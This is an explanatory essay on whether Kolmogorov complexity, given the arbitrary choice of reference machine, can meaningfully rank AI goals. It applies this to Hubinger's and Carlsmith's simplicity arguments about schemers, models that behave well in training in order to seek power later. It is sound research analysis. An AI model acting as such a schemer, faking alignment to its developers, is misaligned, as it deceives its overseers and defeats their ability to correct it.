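# Does it mean anything to say that one goal is a few bits simpler than another? Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of reference machine

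## What is Kolmogorov complexity, and why is it used to compare goals?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it. It measures how much information the object contains. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the idea in the mid-1960s, while Solomonoff was working on inductive reasoning, Kolmogorov on information and Chaitin on randomness. Their work grew into the field now called algorithmic information theory. More recently, some writers on AI safety have used the measure to compare goals. They want to predict which goals a trained AI system will end up with, and they suspect that training tends to produce simple ones, so they need a way to tell which of two goals is simpler.

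### Programs, machines and shortest descriptions

Kolmogorov complexity applies to one object at a time and needs no probabilities, unlike Claude Shannon's older theory of information, which deals with sources that emit messages with given probabilities. *Algorithmic information theory* (Hutter, 2007) illustrates it with two strings of 64 binary digits. The phrase "32 repetitions of '01'" completely describes the first. The second looks like the record of 64 coin flips and presumably has no description shorter than the string itself.

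To make this exact one has to fix what counts as a description. A Turing machine is an idealised computer, a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. The string of bits on the tape at the start is the program, and the string that remains when the machine halts is the output. Some Turing machines are universal machines: given a prefix that encodes the rules of any other machine, followed by a program for that other machine, they produce whatever the other machine would have produced. General-purpose programming languages have the same power, and so, as Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, points out, does Minecraft. The machine or language on which one counts program lengths is the reference machine. For a reference machine U, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

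K_U(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x,

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits.

The Python program `print("01101")` outputs a string of five digits. It has 14 characters, or 112 bits at eight bits per character. A string that repeats 01 a million times has two million digits, but `print("01"*10**6)` outputs it with 17 characters, or 136 bits, only 24 bits more than the program for the short string. Nearly all of the 112 bits for the short string are overhead from the word "print", the brackets and the eight-bit characters. In a language with a three-bit print instruction, the total would be far smaller. This overhead would be negligible for a string with a billion bits of real content, but it makes up most of the total for a short string.

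Most strings have no pattern for a program to exploit. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and fewer than 2^(n-2) programs shorter than n-2 bits, so on any machine more than three quarters of the strings of a given length have no program that saves more than two bits. There is no general way to identify these strings, because no algorithm computes K_U. If one did, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a billion bits and print that string. The program would then describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a program for x shows only that K_U(x) is at most that program's length. Any figure in bits for the complexity of a realistic goal is therefore an estimate or an upper bound, and the difference between two upper bounds can have the wrong sign.

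The conditional complexity K_U(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when U also has the string y. If y is x itself, a short copying program is enough, however long x is. If y has nothing to do with x, it doesn't help, so K_U(x|y) is about as large as K_U(x). The conditional version matters for goals because a capable AI system already has a detailed model of the world, and a goal may take few extra bits to specify if that model contains the concepts the goal uses.

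### From program length to odds

So far nothing connects being short with being likely. Solomonoff made the connection by imagining a universal machine that runs a random program. Flip a fair coin for each bit. Any particular program of n bits then comes up with probability 2^-n, and the probability that U outputs x is the sum over all the programs that output it:

P_U(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over every p with U(p) = x.

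In its original form this sum was infinite. Some machine ignores its input and always outputs x. Once U has read the prefix that makes it simulate that machine, every continuation counts as a program for x. There are 2^n continuations of length n, each with weight 2^-n, so each of the infinitely many lengths adds the same amount to the sum.

In the 1970s Leonid Levin and Chaitin removed the problem by requiring programs to be self-delimiting, which means that the machine can tell from the bits it has read when a program is over. No complete program is then the beginning of another, and a set of strings with this property is called a prefix-free code. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free code, but a code containing both 0 and 01 would not be prefix-free. The weights of those four strings are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of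 a prefix-free code never add up to more than 1. With self-delimiting programs, P_U is therefore a probability distribution, except that its total falls short of 1 because some coin flips lead to programs that never halt. From here on, K_U means the length of the shortest self-delimiting program.

This distribution is the universal prior, a prior being a set of probabilities that one holds before seeing any evidence. The shortest program for x contributes 2^-K_U(x) to the sum, and the coding theorem, which Bédard proves, shows that all the longer programs together can raise the total only by a constant factor, the same for every x. If one ignores that factor, complexity converts directly into odds:

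P_U(a) / P_U(b) ≈ 2^(K_U(b) - K_U(a)).

Each bit by which a is simpler than b doubles the odds in favour of a. A 5-bit difference makes the odds 32 to 1, and a 50-bit difference makes them about 10^15 to 1. An error in the bit count that looks small can therefore turn even odds into near certainty.

The constant factor can't always be ignored either. Bédard gives the example of a string with three programs of the minimum length and four programs one bit longer. Its weight in the universal prior is five times 2^-K_U(x), which is equivalent to lowering its complexity by about 2.3 bits. A rival string with a complexity two bits lower, but with only one short program, would be slightly less probable. So even on a fixed machine, a string whose K_U is a bit or two lower is not necessarily more probable under the universal prior.

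### How training leaves the goal open

AI systems acquire goals indirectly. The systems are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected processing units. A network's architecture fixes how many units it has, how they connect and what arithmetic they perform. Most leading systems use an architecture called the transformer. The weights are adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections, and they usually start out random. During training, the network processes an example, the training software measures the error, and an algorithm called gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error and makes that change. After many repetitions, the network performs well. In reinforcement learning, where the network controls an agent that acts, a reward for good results replaces the measured error.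 No one writes a goal into the weights at any stage, and the feedback depends only on what the network does.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) define the parameter-function map as the rule by which an architecture turns a setting of its weights into an input-output function. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the behaviour. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, but the people who will live with the system care about the function. Two functions can agree on every training input and still disagree on other inputs.

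In a well-known case, researchers trained a video game agent to collect a gold coin that always lay at the edge of the level, and the agent learned to run to the edge. Getting the coin and reaching the edge had earned the same reward in training. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, notes that moving the coin around during training would fix this. Choosing better training levels also helps more generally. In the grid-world experiments of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents learned the wrong goal less often when training concentrated on levels where they fell far short of the best possible result. But this kind of fix only works if the two goals lead to different behaviour in some training situations. Hubinger worries mainly about schemers, models that perform well in training as a means to power later, and a schemer would behave like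 a well-meaning model in every training situation.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same ambiguity systematically. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and gave most of them a second round of training. An agent that seeks crosses and an agent that seeks red things would perform identically in a maze where the only object is a red cross. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, for all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and counted which object it reached first. The agents had consistent preferences, even though training had not rewarded any particular choice between, say, a black cross and a red ring. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape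 generally influenced their choices more than colour. Hubinger cites an image classifier that favoured colour instead. It was trained on blue and red shapes, and when the colours were swapped, it always sorted by colour. In both cases the training data fitted either feature equally well.

When the training data fits more than one goal, something else must determine which one the agent learns. Machine-learning researchers call this inductive bias. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows in general that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in new situations.

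### The simplicity argument

One proposal is that the inductive bias favours simplicity. On this view, when several goals would produce the same behaviour in training, training is more likely to yield a simpler one. So if goal a is simpler than goal b, a is more likely, other things being equal.

Kolmogorov complexity is appealing for comparing goals because it gives each goal a number, and the universal prior turns the difference between two numbers into odds. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) reports that Hubinger measures a model's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in its weights. Carlsmith notes that this measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity.

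The premise that training favours simple goals is open to dispute. Hubinger considers two pictures of training. In one, the outcome depends heavily on what happens to form early in the run; in the other, similar runs all converge on the simplest model that fits the data. The argument in its plain form needs the second picture, and he leaned only slightly towards it. Carlsmith finds one reason for the premise fairly convincing, that a goal that occupies fewer weights leaves more of them free for earning reward. He is less impressed by the analogy with science. Simple theories deserve some preference because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a learner that favours such theories makes better predictions. This defence does not carry over easily to goals, because a goal is not a prediction and there is no true goal for it to match.

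K_U applies to strings, and a goal is not a string. For other kinds of object, Hutter explains, one first specifies a default coding and then takes the complexity of the coded version. Sometimes the coding is obvious. A function that answers yes or no for each combination of seven yes-or-no inputs has 128 combinations to answer, so listing its answers in a fixed order gives a string of 128 bits. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) encodes functions this way. Goals usually have more than one reasonable coding, because a goal could be treated as a sentence of English, a function from states of the world to rewards, a function from camera images to rewards, or an agent's entire pattern of behaviour.

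The maze agents show how the encoding of the input can affect whether "seek red things" is simpler than "seek crosses". If the input is a list of labels that gives the colour and shape of each object, each goal takes one comparison and the two are about equally complex. Brown and Young's agents received images of 128 by 128 pixels. A program that works on pixels can detect red by testing them one at a time, but it needs extra code about how pixels are arranged to detect a cross, so "seek red things" is the simpler goal. The agents tended to favour shape, although neither encoding makes "seek crosses" the simpler goal.

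Even if both sides agree on an encoding, they still have to choose the reference machine, the U in K_U. Carlsmith notes that discussions of complexity often pass over this choice because it only adds a constant, and says it is not clear to him when such constants matter. The argument rests on the invariance theorem, under which switching from one machine to another changes a string's complexity by at most a constant that is the same for every string. But the theorem puts no general limit on how large that constant can be. Someone who says that one goal is five bits simpler than another, and offers odds of 32 to 1 on that basis, still has to specify the machine.

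## What does the invariance theorem guarantee, and how large is its constant?

Textbooks usually write K(x) without naming the machine because of the invariance theorem. Hutter credits the theorem to Solomonoff in 1964, Kolmogorov in 1965 and Chaitin in 1969, and notes that many people date the birth of algorithmic information theory from it. It holds for every string and has a very short proof. Its usefulness for comparing two goals depends almost entirely on the size of its constant.

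### The theorem and its proof

Let U be a universal machine and V any machine at all. Then there is a number c_UV, the translation constant, such that for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c_UV.

To prove this, take a prefix v that makes U imitate V, so that U(vp) = V(p) for every program p. Such a prefix exists because U is universal. Let q be the shortest program for x on V. Then U(vq) = V(q) = x, so vq is a program for x on U of length |v| + K_V(x). The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that, so the inequality holds with c_UV = |v|.

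A programmer would call v an interpreter for V, written in the language of U. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes Solomonoff's name for it, "translation instructions". The interpreter must run every program for V, so it does not depend on x, and one constant covers all strings. The same proof works for conditional complexity, with a constant that depends on neither x nor the extra string y.

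If V is also universal, the theorem applies with the machines swapped, which gives a second constant, c_VU. The gap K_U(x) - K_V(x) then always lies between -c_VU and c_UV. As Bédard points out, a single number therefore limits how much the shortest LISP program and the shortest Python program for a string can differ in length, no matter which string it is.

Complexity is usually described as independent of the machine "up to a constant". The constant limits the size of the gap between a string's complexities on two machines, but the gap itself can vary from string to string. It might be 3 bits for one string and -200 for another. If the gap were the same for every string, it would cancel when we subtracted one string's complexity from another's, and the choice of machine would not affect any comparison.

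The proof also requires more of U than the ability to run any program. Bédard describes a machine that can simulate all the others, but only when the simulated program is written in unary, as a row of ones. A 20-bit program then takes more than a million ones, and the overhead grows with the program, so no constant bounds it. Even among machines that satisfy the theorem, the constant depends on how the machine reads its prefixes. The standard machine in a textbook by André Nies, quoted by Bauwens and colleagues, identifies the e-th machine on a fixed list by e-1 zeros followed by a one. The millionth machine therefore requires a million-bit prefix, whereas Bédard's self-delimiting code for numbers would identify it in 39 bits.

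### What follows for a difference between two goals

Take two goals a and b, encoded as strings, and write D_U for the complexity difference K_U(a) - K_U(b) and D_V for the difference on V. The theorem gives one inequality for each goal:

K_U(a) ≤ K_V(a) + c_UV

K_V(b) ≤ K_U(b) + c_VU.

Adding them and rearranging gives D_U ≤ D_V + c_UV + c_VU. The same argument with the machines exchanged limits the error in the other direction, so

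|D_U - D_V| ≤ c_UV + c_VU.

If a is simpler than b on V by more than c_UV + c_VU bits, then a is also simpler on U. If the difference is smaller, a may still be simpler on U, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Both constants enter the sum, so a short interpreter in one direction isn't enough to make it small. A short interpreter in one direction is easy to arrange. Bauwens and colleagues show how to modify a universal machine so that each of a hundred or so chosen operations takes only a ten-bit prefix. One could do the same for languages and build a machine U that imitates any of about a thousand of them with ten extra bits each. But suppose that some string has a Python program 500 bits shorter than its shortest LISP program. Its shortest description on U is at most ten bits longer than that Python program, and so at least 490 bits shorter than its shortest LISP program. The constant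 for translating from U to LISP is therefore at least 490 bits, and the sum remains large.

### How many bits?

In 1965 Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a reference machine without being arbitrary. He expected complexities on different "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, though he gave no argument for this figure. He therefore considered the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. That seems right, since the novel's complexity presumably runs to millions of bits, and a few hundred is a tiny fraction of that.

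In a 1977 paper, Leonid Levin described a way to construct concrete reference machines. He thought it likely that the constants between them and other natural choices would stay below a few hundred bits, and for one version he hoped for several tens of bits. He did not prove either figure. Bauwens and colleagues say that apparently nobody has used his machine since, for practical or theoretical purposes.

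Writing the interpreters gave actual values for the constant. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, compared two very small languages, lambda calculus and combinatory logic. In lambda calculus everything is a function, including the data. Combinatory logic builds its functions from two basic ones, S and K. Lambda calculus must be adapted before the theorem applies to it. *turing complete vs turing universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that no fixed prefix can make plain lambda calculus imitate a machine that reads bits, because the bits must themselves be lambda terms. In Tromp's encoding those terms take six or seven bits each, so the overhead would grow with the length of the data. He therefore lets a program consist of a lambda term followed by raw bits.

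With that change, Tromp obtained what he calls the first concrete instance of the invariance theorem. Complexity in lambda calculus exceeds complexity in combinatory logic by at most 130 bits. He gives a bound of 617 bits in the other direction, without a proof. A comparison of two strings in one language is therefore certain to carry over to the other only if their complexities differ by more than the sum of these bounds, 747 bits. Under the universal prior, switching languages could change the odds between two strings by a factor of up to about 10^225 (ignoring the small correction for longer programs). The bounds are this large even though the languages are closely related and Tromp had worked hard to shorten their interpreters.

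For less similar languages, the figures are higher or incomplete. Tromp's later web page, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, gives an interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions, that takes 829 bits in a version of his language that works with bytes. That is about five times as long as his 167-bit program for generating the infinite sequence that marks which numbers are prime. He leaves the reverse interpreter as an exercise, so one of the two constants in the sum is missing.

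Bauwens and colleagues cite two more of Tromp's results, which can give a sense of scale but measure other things. The first is a universal machine that he compressed to 425 bits of combinatory logic, which gives an idea of how long an interpreter is in such a minimal language. The second is an inequality about pairs of strings, which states that on his machine K(x, y) is at most K(x) + K(y|x*) + 1876, where x* is the shortest program for x. This inequality concerns a single machine, so 1876 bits is not a translation constant. Such numbers also depend heavily on programming effort. Tromp's figure for the same inequality was 2288 in 2006, and his later page gives 657. Any interpreter written so far gives only an upper bound on the translation constant, because someone may write a shorter one.

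Ordinary programming languages have larger constants, which Bauwens and colleagues estimate from early computers. When computers had 32 kilobytes of memory, an interpreter or compiler for a fairly rich language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. That suggests constants of 10^4 to 10^5 bits, which Kolmogorov had hoped to avoid. They call this a rough analogy, and it probably overstates the minimum, since programmers wanted their interpreters and compilers to be fast and usable and had no reason to save every bit. Tromp's figures err the other way because he picked languages with short interpreters. A few hundred bits seems a reasonable guess for two languages designed to be minimal, but anything below thousands is hard to justify for two everyday programming languages.

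These numbers describe the worst case over all strings, and two languages may agree much better on a particular string. Tromp compares his 167-bit program for the primes with a well-known Haskell program of 23 bytes, or 184 bits. The lengths differ by 17 bits, although a full Haskell interpreter would be far longer than that. So the translation constant can be much larger than the actual disagreement. This helps people who compare goals, but the theorem can't be used to predict which strings two machines will agree on, and even 17 bits is enough to outweigh a five-bit difference between two goals.

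### Complexity in an exponent

How large a constant is tolerable depends on how the complexity is used. Levin pointed out that in some constructions complexity appears in the exponent of an important expression, where the acceptable size of the constant "can be measured only in tens of bits". Ideally, he wrote, the arbitrary part would be only a few bits, but that would require a very explicit idea of which machines are natural, which he thought hard to achieve.

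The universal prior is an expression of this kind, and even Levin's tens of bits are too many when the difference between two goals is small. Suppose that a is five bits simpler than b on V, and that c_UV + c_VU is only 20 bits, far lower than any sum that Tromp achieved. The odds on V are then 32 to 1 in favour of a, but on U they could be as extreme as 32,768 to 1 against a.

Bauwens and colleagues discuss another exponential case, the question of when a result is too remarkable to attribute to chance. A thousand tails in a row would convince anyone that a coin is not fair, although every other sequence of a thousand flips is just as improbable. The row of tails stands out because it is simple. They therefore measure the strength of the evidence by multiplying the probability of an event by 2 to the power of its complexity, with smaller products meaning stronger evidence. An event with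 complexity 100 and probability 2^-1000 scores 2^-900. An event with complexity 1000 and probability 2^-2000 scores 2^-1000, so it is the stronger evidence.

Even with a constant of 300 bits, either event would be overwhelming evidence against a fair coin, because even 2^-600 is extremely small. It is much less certain which event is stronger evidence, since their scores differ by only 100 bits. The simplicity argument about goals depends on this kind of ranking. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using a particular complexity function as a formal standard of statistical proof in court, because the required precision seems to them "completely unrealistic".

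### Statements that survive a change of constant

Most of the theory doesn't require knowing the constant. Bauwens and colleagues call a statement O(1)-robust if it stays true when the complexities change by any bounded amount. O(1) denotes a quantity that stays below some fixed limit. For example, the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the sum of their separate complexities plus some multiple of log n, where n is the length of the longer string. The logarithmic term can absorb any fixed number of bits, so the statement holds on every universal machine.

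Other results need to be strengthened slightly to be robust. "No algorithm computes K_U" isn't robust, since a bounded change to an uncomputable function might make it computable. But the proof establishes that no algorithm computes any function within a bounded distance of K_U, and this stronger version is robust. Some exact statements aren't robust but still hold on every machine. For example, for every n, some string of n bits has no program shorter than n bits. Subtracting a large enough constant from all the complexities would make this false, but it holds on every machine because there are fewer programs shorter than n bits than there are strings of n bits.

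Some statements about complexity depend on the machine and can't be made independent of it. Bauwens and colleagues mention universal machines on which every complexity is even, and others on which every complexity is odd. One way to get even complexities is to take any universal machine and add 1 to the front of its odd-length programs and 01 to the front of its even-length programs. The new machine is not strictly universal, because it accepts no programs of odd length, but they prove that some strictly universal machine gives every string the same complexity as the new machine does. Complexities of 5, 6 and 7 bits on the old machine become 6, 8 and 8 on the new one. The one-bit difference between the first two strings grows to two bits, and the one-bit difference between the last two disappears.

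If all complexities on a machine are even, or all are odd, then any two of them differ by an even number of bits. So no goal is exactly one bit simpler than another on such a machine, whatever the goals are and however one encodes them. Converting a machine into one of these adds at most two bits to any program.

A more surprising example concerns random strings. A string is random on U if no program shorter than the string produces it, this time without requiring programs to be self-delimiting. Suppose a computer can check in one step whether any given string is random on U. Whether it can quickly solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, depends on U. No ordinary algorithm can solve that problem at any speed. Here "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Milovanov showed in 2025 that the computer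 can do this for one universal machine, and in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026) he constructed another for which it can't.

Milovanov's 2026 machine runs any ordinary program after a fixed number of zeros, so it raises no string's complexity by more than that number of bits. Programs that begin with a one go to a special function, which assigns short descriptions to selected strings so that every fast method fails somewhere. Without the requirement of speed, the choice of machine doesn't matter, because Martin Kummer had already proved that on every universal machine, information about which strings are random is enough to solve the halting problem, given enough time.

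Even specialists sometimes forget the constant. Bauwens and colleagues point out that a proof in the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, about tournaments in which everyone plays everyone else, bounds a complexity with no constant at all. Read literally, the bound is false for a universal machine. Replacing the universal machine with a decoder built for the proof repairs it and makes the figures exact. Someone who wants exact figures for goals could also name a decoder, but would then have to explain why training should favour goals with short descriptions under that decoder.

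### Growing sequences and fixed strings

The theorem is most useful when the objects grow without limit. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) gives the example of a random infinite sequence. On any suitable universal machine U, the first N digits of such a sequence have complexity at least N - c(U), where c(U) does not depend on N. The smallest c(U) that works varies with the machine, but if a sequence has such a constant on one machine, it has one on all of them. The same infinite sequences are therefore random on every such machine. A sequence's long-run complexity per digit is also the same on every such machine, because a fixed constant divided by N shrinks towards zero.

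The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for long finite strings. A program of 55 bits on Tromp's machine prints 65,536 ones. Most strings of that length have no program that saves more than two bits, so a typical one is more complex than the row of ones by at least 65,479 bits. Because this difference is far more than 747 bits, the row of ones is sure to be simpler in combinatory logic too. The same would hold in a language with constants of 10^4 bits in each direction. With constants of 10^5 bits, the theorem would no longer settle even this comparison, although nobody would seriously doubt the answer. The theorem guarantees much less for short strings, and *LT^2C^2* (2013), which is about measuring the complexity of short sequences, describes their dependence on the machine as "a fundamental problem".

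Solomonoff wanted his prior for prediction, where the constant does fairly little harm because data keep arriving. A predictor that starts from the universal prior of U can come to match one based on another machine by learning the bits of the interpreter, as *turing complete vs turing universal* notes. After enough data, the initial disagreement has mostly disappeared. But if two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training, the data never favour one over the other, so training never changes the odds that the choice of machine gave them at the start.

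Mathematicians sometimes remove an unwanted constant by letting the size of the problem grow. A proof described by Bauwens and colleagues replaces one object with N independently chosen objects of the same kind. As N increases, the complexities grow in proportion to N, and the constants become negligible beside them. This doesn't help with a single goal, because a program can print the same string N times with a loop. N copies of a goal therefore have hardly more complexity than one copy, and the difference between two goals does not grow in proportion to N.

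For two fixed goals a and b, knowing that a constant exists is uninformative, because K_U(a), K_U(b), K_V(a) and K_V(b) are finite, and some constant bounds the differences between any four finite numbers. The invariance theorem becomes informative here only once someone has named both machines and written interpreters in both directions whose combined length is less than the difference in complexity between the goals. Conditional complexity makes this harder. Giving both machines a detailed model of the world, y, may shrink that difference, but the theorem's constant does not shrink, because it has to work for every possible y.

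## How many bits separate the goals that are being compared?

A translation constant of several hundred bits would matter little if the goals differed by millions of bits. Nobody has measured the difference, because nobody can write either goal as a program, let alone find the shortest such program. Hubinger has argued that a schemer's goal can be simpler than a well-meaning model's, and a year later Carlsmith tried to estimate by how much.

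### Hubinger's decomposition

*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, compares three classes of model that all behave perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the training objective itself as its goal. A corrigibly aligned model has a goal that leads it to the objective indirectly, such as doing whatever a certain person wants. A deceptively aligned model, which is Hubinger's term for a schemer, has some unrelated goal. Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough to force all three classes of model to understand exactly what the developers want.

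He pictures each model as having three parts: a world model, an optimization procedure that finds ways to achieve a goal in that world, and the goal. He doesn't claim that real networks divide up this way, but it gives him something definite to analyse. The complexity of a model is then roughly a sum:

K_U(model) ≈ K_U(world model) + K_U(optimization procedure) + K_U(goal).

Every model that does well has to understand the world and be able to plan, so he treats the first two terms as the same for all classes, which leaves only the goals to compare.

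An internally aligned model must contain a full description of the training objective. A corrigibly aligned model needs only the simplest instruction that always leads to the objective, which may be shorter. Hubinger gives the example of a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This rule is short, but a duckling raised by humans would follow the wrong creature, and a rule that always finds the mother has to be longer. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including one as simple as accumulating gold coins or paperclips. Training for a more complicated objective therefore lengthens the descriptions of the aligned goals without lengthening that of the schemer's goal. Hubinger concludes that for a complicated enough objective, the schemer's goal is the simplest of the three.

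A schemer does need extra reasoning, since it has to work out that behaving well now will bring it more gold coins later. Hubinger argues that this adds computing time but not description length, because any general planner would reach the same conclusion without extra code. He therefore thinks a bias towards fast computation would count against schemers, though he expects developers to move away from such a bias because it makes models generalise worse.

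Hubinger compares only the simplest goal in each class. This is a reasonable shortcut under the universal prior unless a class contains many goals nearly as short as the simplest one. A thousand goals that are each five bits longer than the simplest one together outweigh it by about 31 to 1. Since Hubinger thinks there are vastly more possible schemers than aligned models, the shortcut probably understates his case.

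The sum is also only approximate. Joining the three parts gives a program for the whole model, but a shorter one may exist. The theory guarantees that complexities add up only to within a constant, and Tromp's bound for one direction of that rule is 657 bits. So even on a single machine, cancelling the world model could introduce an error larger than a small difference between two goals.

Hubinger's talk gives no figure for the difference. In the comments below the transcript, Thomas Larsen asked how his view would change if training pushed two or four times as hard against deception. Hubinger answered that those factors amount to only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if so small a gap separated deceptive from non-deceptive models, in either direction, for almost any training setup. That gap includes everything that makes one model more likely than another, and the length of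 the goal is only one part of it.

In the same reply, he put the chance of eventually getting a schemer at about 90% from continually scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments and about 70% from continually scaling up language models. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. These percentages can't be converted into a gap in bits, because someone who is certain that the gap is at least 20 bits but only 70% sure that it favours schemers would also answer 70%.

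### Carlsmith's million parameters

In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his report on scheming, Carlsmith adopts the three-part picture for the sake of argument and asks how much less complex a schemer's goal could be. He has doubts about the picture. Reasoning about why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating might take additional parameters (weights), which would reduce the schemer's advantage.

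The answer depends first on what the developers are training for. If they want the model to get gold coins within a single training episode, the intended goal is about as simple as a schemer's. Hubinger and his co-authors have suggested elsewhere that predicting the next word of a text with little error is similarly simple, which is one reason for Hubinger's relative optimism about pure language modelling. Carlsmith doesn't see why that goal should be much simpler than seeking reward on the episode. His estimates use a harder case, an objective such as following instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way.

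He first estimates how many parameters a network needs to represent a concept. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them, or ten billion, for concepts about as complex as honesty. If it represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes about a million parameters at most. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would then save at most 999,999 parameters by leaving honesty out of its goal, or about a millionth of the network's parameters.

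Carlsmith considers this estimate quite conservative, but it could instead be too low. Honesty, lying and promising presumably use many of the same parameters. If the 10,000 concepts share parameters, dividing the total by 10,000 understates how many it would take to build one concept from nothing. Parameters and bits are also different units, since a 16-bit parameter can hold up to 16 bits of information.

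These uncertainties matter less than they seem to, because a schemer's network also has to represent honesty in order to fake what the developers want. Carlsmith therefore considers the complexity a goal adds to a good world model, which means replacing K_U(goal) with K_U(goal|world model). He expects this added complexity to be extremely small, because training could reuse the parameters that already represent a concept. His example is a person who understands both pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but once the person has learned both, it isn't obvious that aiming at *wabi-sabi* takes more parameters than aiming at pleasure.

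### Pointers and the database of concepts

In this picture, the goal only has to contain a pointer to a concept already in the world model, something like the instruction "go for that". Carlsmith asks why pointing to a complex concept should take a longer instruction than pointing to a simple one.

One possible reason is that the network keeps its concepts in something like a numbered database, with the simpler ones first. Pleasure might take 23 parameters to represent and be number 15, while *wabi-sabi* takes 10,000 and is number 125,355. The larger number takes "a few more bits to specify". Carlsmith offers this only as a toy example and says it would still need explaining why concepts that take fewer parameters to represent should also take fewer bits to look up.

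For the same database and concepts, the difference in length between the two pointers depends on how one writes the numbers. In ordinary binary, 15 has four digits and 125,355 has 17, so the pointer to pleasure is 13 bits shorter. Under the universal prior, that makes pleasure 8,192 times as likely. But programs for the universal prior have to be self-delimiting, and ordinary binary numbers aren't. A common solution is to put a row of zeros in front of each number, one fewer than it has digits. The pointers then take 7 and 33 bits, so the difference doubles to 26 bits and the odds rise to about 67 million to 1. If one instead writes every number with 17 digits, padding the shorter ones with leading zeros, the pointers are equally long and the odds are even.

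Carlsmith thinks the best version of the simplicity argument doesn't tie how easy a concept is to point to with how easy it is to represent. Some concepts may be easier than others to turn into goals, for whatever reason. If the intended goal is number 12,634 and reward on the episode is number 35,364, a schemer's goal has the shortest pointer as long as any suitable goal is among the first hundred. In ordinary binary, number 100 takes seven digits, compared with 14 for the intended goal and 16 for reward, so the schemer saves at least seven bits. This version doesn't require human values to be complicated, but our intuitions about which concepts are complex no longer help us judge it, because it depends on how easily a network can reuse a concept.

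### The fifty-bit bound

To get an upper limit, Carlsmith supposes that the world model contains 2^50 concepts that could become goals, which is about 10^15. There are 2^50 strings of 50 bits, so each concept can have its own, and the average pointer need not be longer than 50 bits. He also assumes that the network's pointers are reasonably efficient on average, that the simplest well-behaved alternative to a schemer's goal has a pointer of roughly average length, and that each bit takes one parameter. Even if the schemer's pointer needed no parameters, it would then save at most 50, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. Carlsmith expects the details to be tricky and doesn't try to work them out.

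A gap of 50 bits is possible even when the pointers are efficient. If one favoured concept has the pointer 0, and every other concept has a 1 followed by its 50-bit string, the average pointer is just under 51 bits long and the favoured concept is 50 bits simpler than each of the others. But the calculation doesn't determine which concept is favoured. It could equally be gold coins or the training objective. And if the network instead uses each concept's 50-bit string as its pointer, no goal is simpler than any other.

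The assumption that the alternative goal has an average pointer matters much more. One of the 2^50 concepts could have a 1,000-bit pointer and raise the average by less than a trillionth of a bit. A goal like following instructions helpfully, harmlessly and honestly may also need several concepts. Three average pointers take 150 bits, not counting the bits that specify how to weigh the concepts against each other. So 50 bits is a fair limit for a goal that consists of one ordinary concept, but it could be several times too low for the kind of goal developers have in mind.

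The number of concepts matters less. A world model with one concept for each of the roughly 500,000 words in Webster's unabridged dictionary would need pointers of only 19 bits, and a million times as many concepts would add only 20 bits. Having many goals to choose from doesn't help the schemers either. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of their pointers sum to at most 1. An average pointer has a weight of 2^-50, so all the schemers' goals combined have an advantage of at most 50 bits over a single goal with an average pointer.

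### Does an aligned model need a longer pointer?

Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's talk, argued that the difference between the goals might disappear. A schemer plans to do well in training, so it needs some way to pick out the training objective in its world model. If it has to store a pointer to the objective, an aligned model can use the same pointer as its goal. If the schemer's world model has to contain something extra to pick out the objective, the two world models aren't equally complex, and their complexities don't cancel in the comparison.

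Hubinger's response relies on the difference between weights and activations, the temporary values a network computes while processing an input. Training has to write an aligned model's goal into the weights. A schemer can work out the training objective each time from its knowledge of the world and its aim of getting through training, so the objective appears only in its activations. Working it out takes longer to compute but doesn't lengthen the model's description.

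Kirk objected that an aligned model could run the same computation and adopt the result as its goal. After a conversation with Hubinger, he accepted a version of the argument in which the world model is very simple, perhaps little more than the laws of physics, and the network derives everything else as it runs. Such a world model has no stored concept of honesty for a pointer to refer to. The aligned model must therefore specify the training objective in full, while the schemer still needs only a simple goal because it works out the rest by planning.

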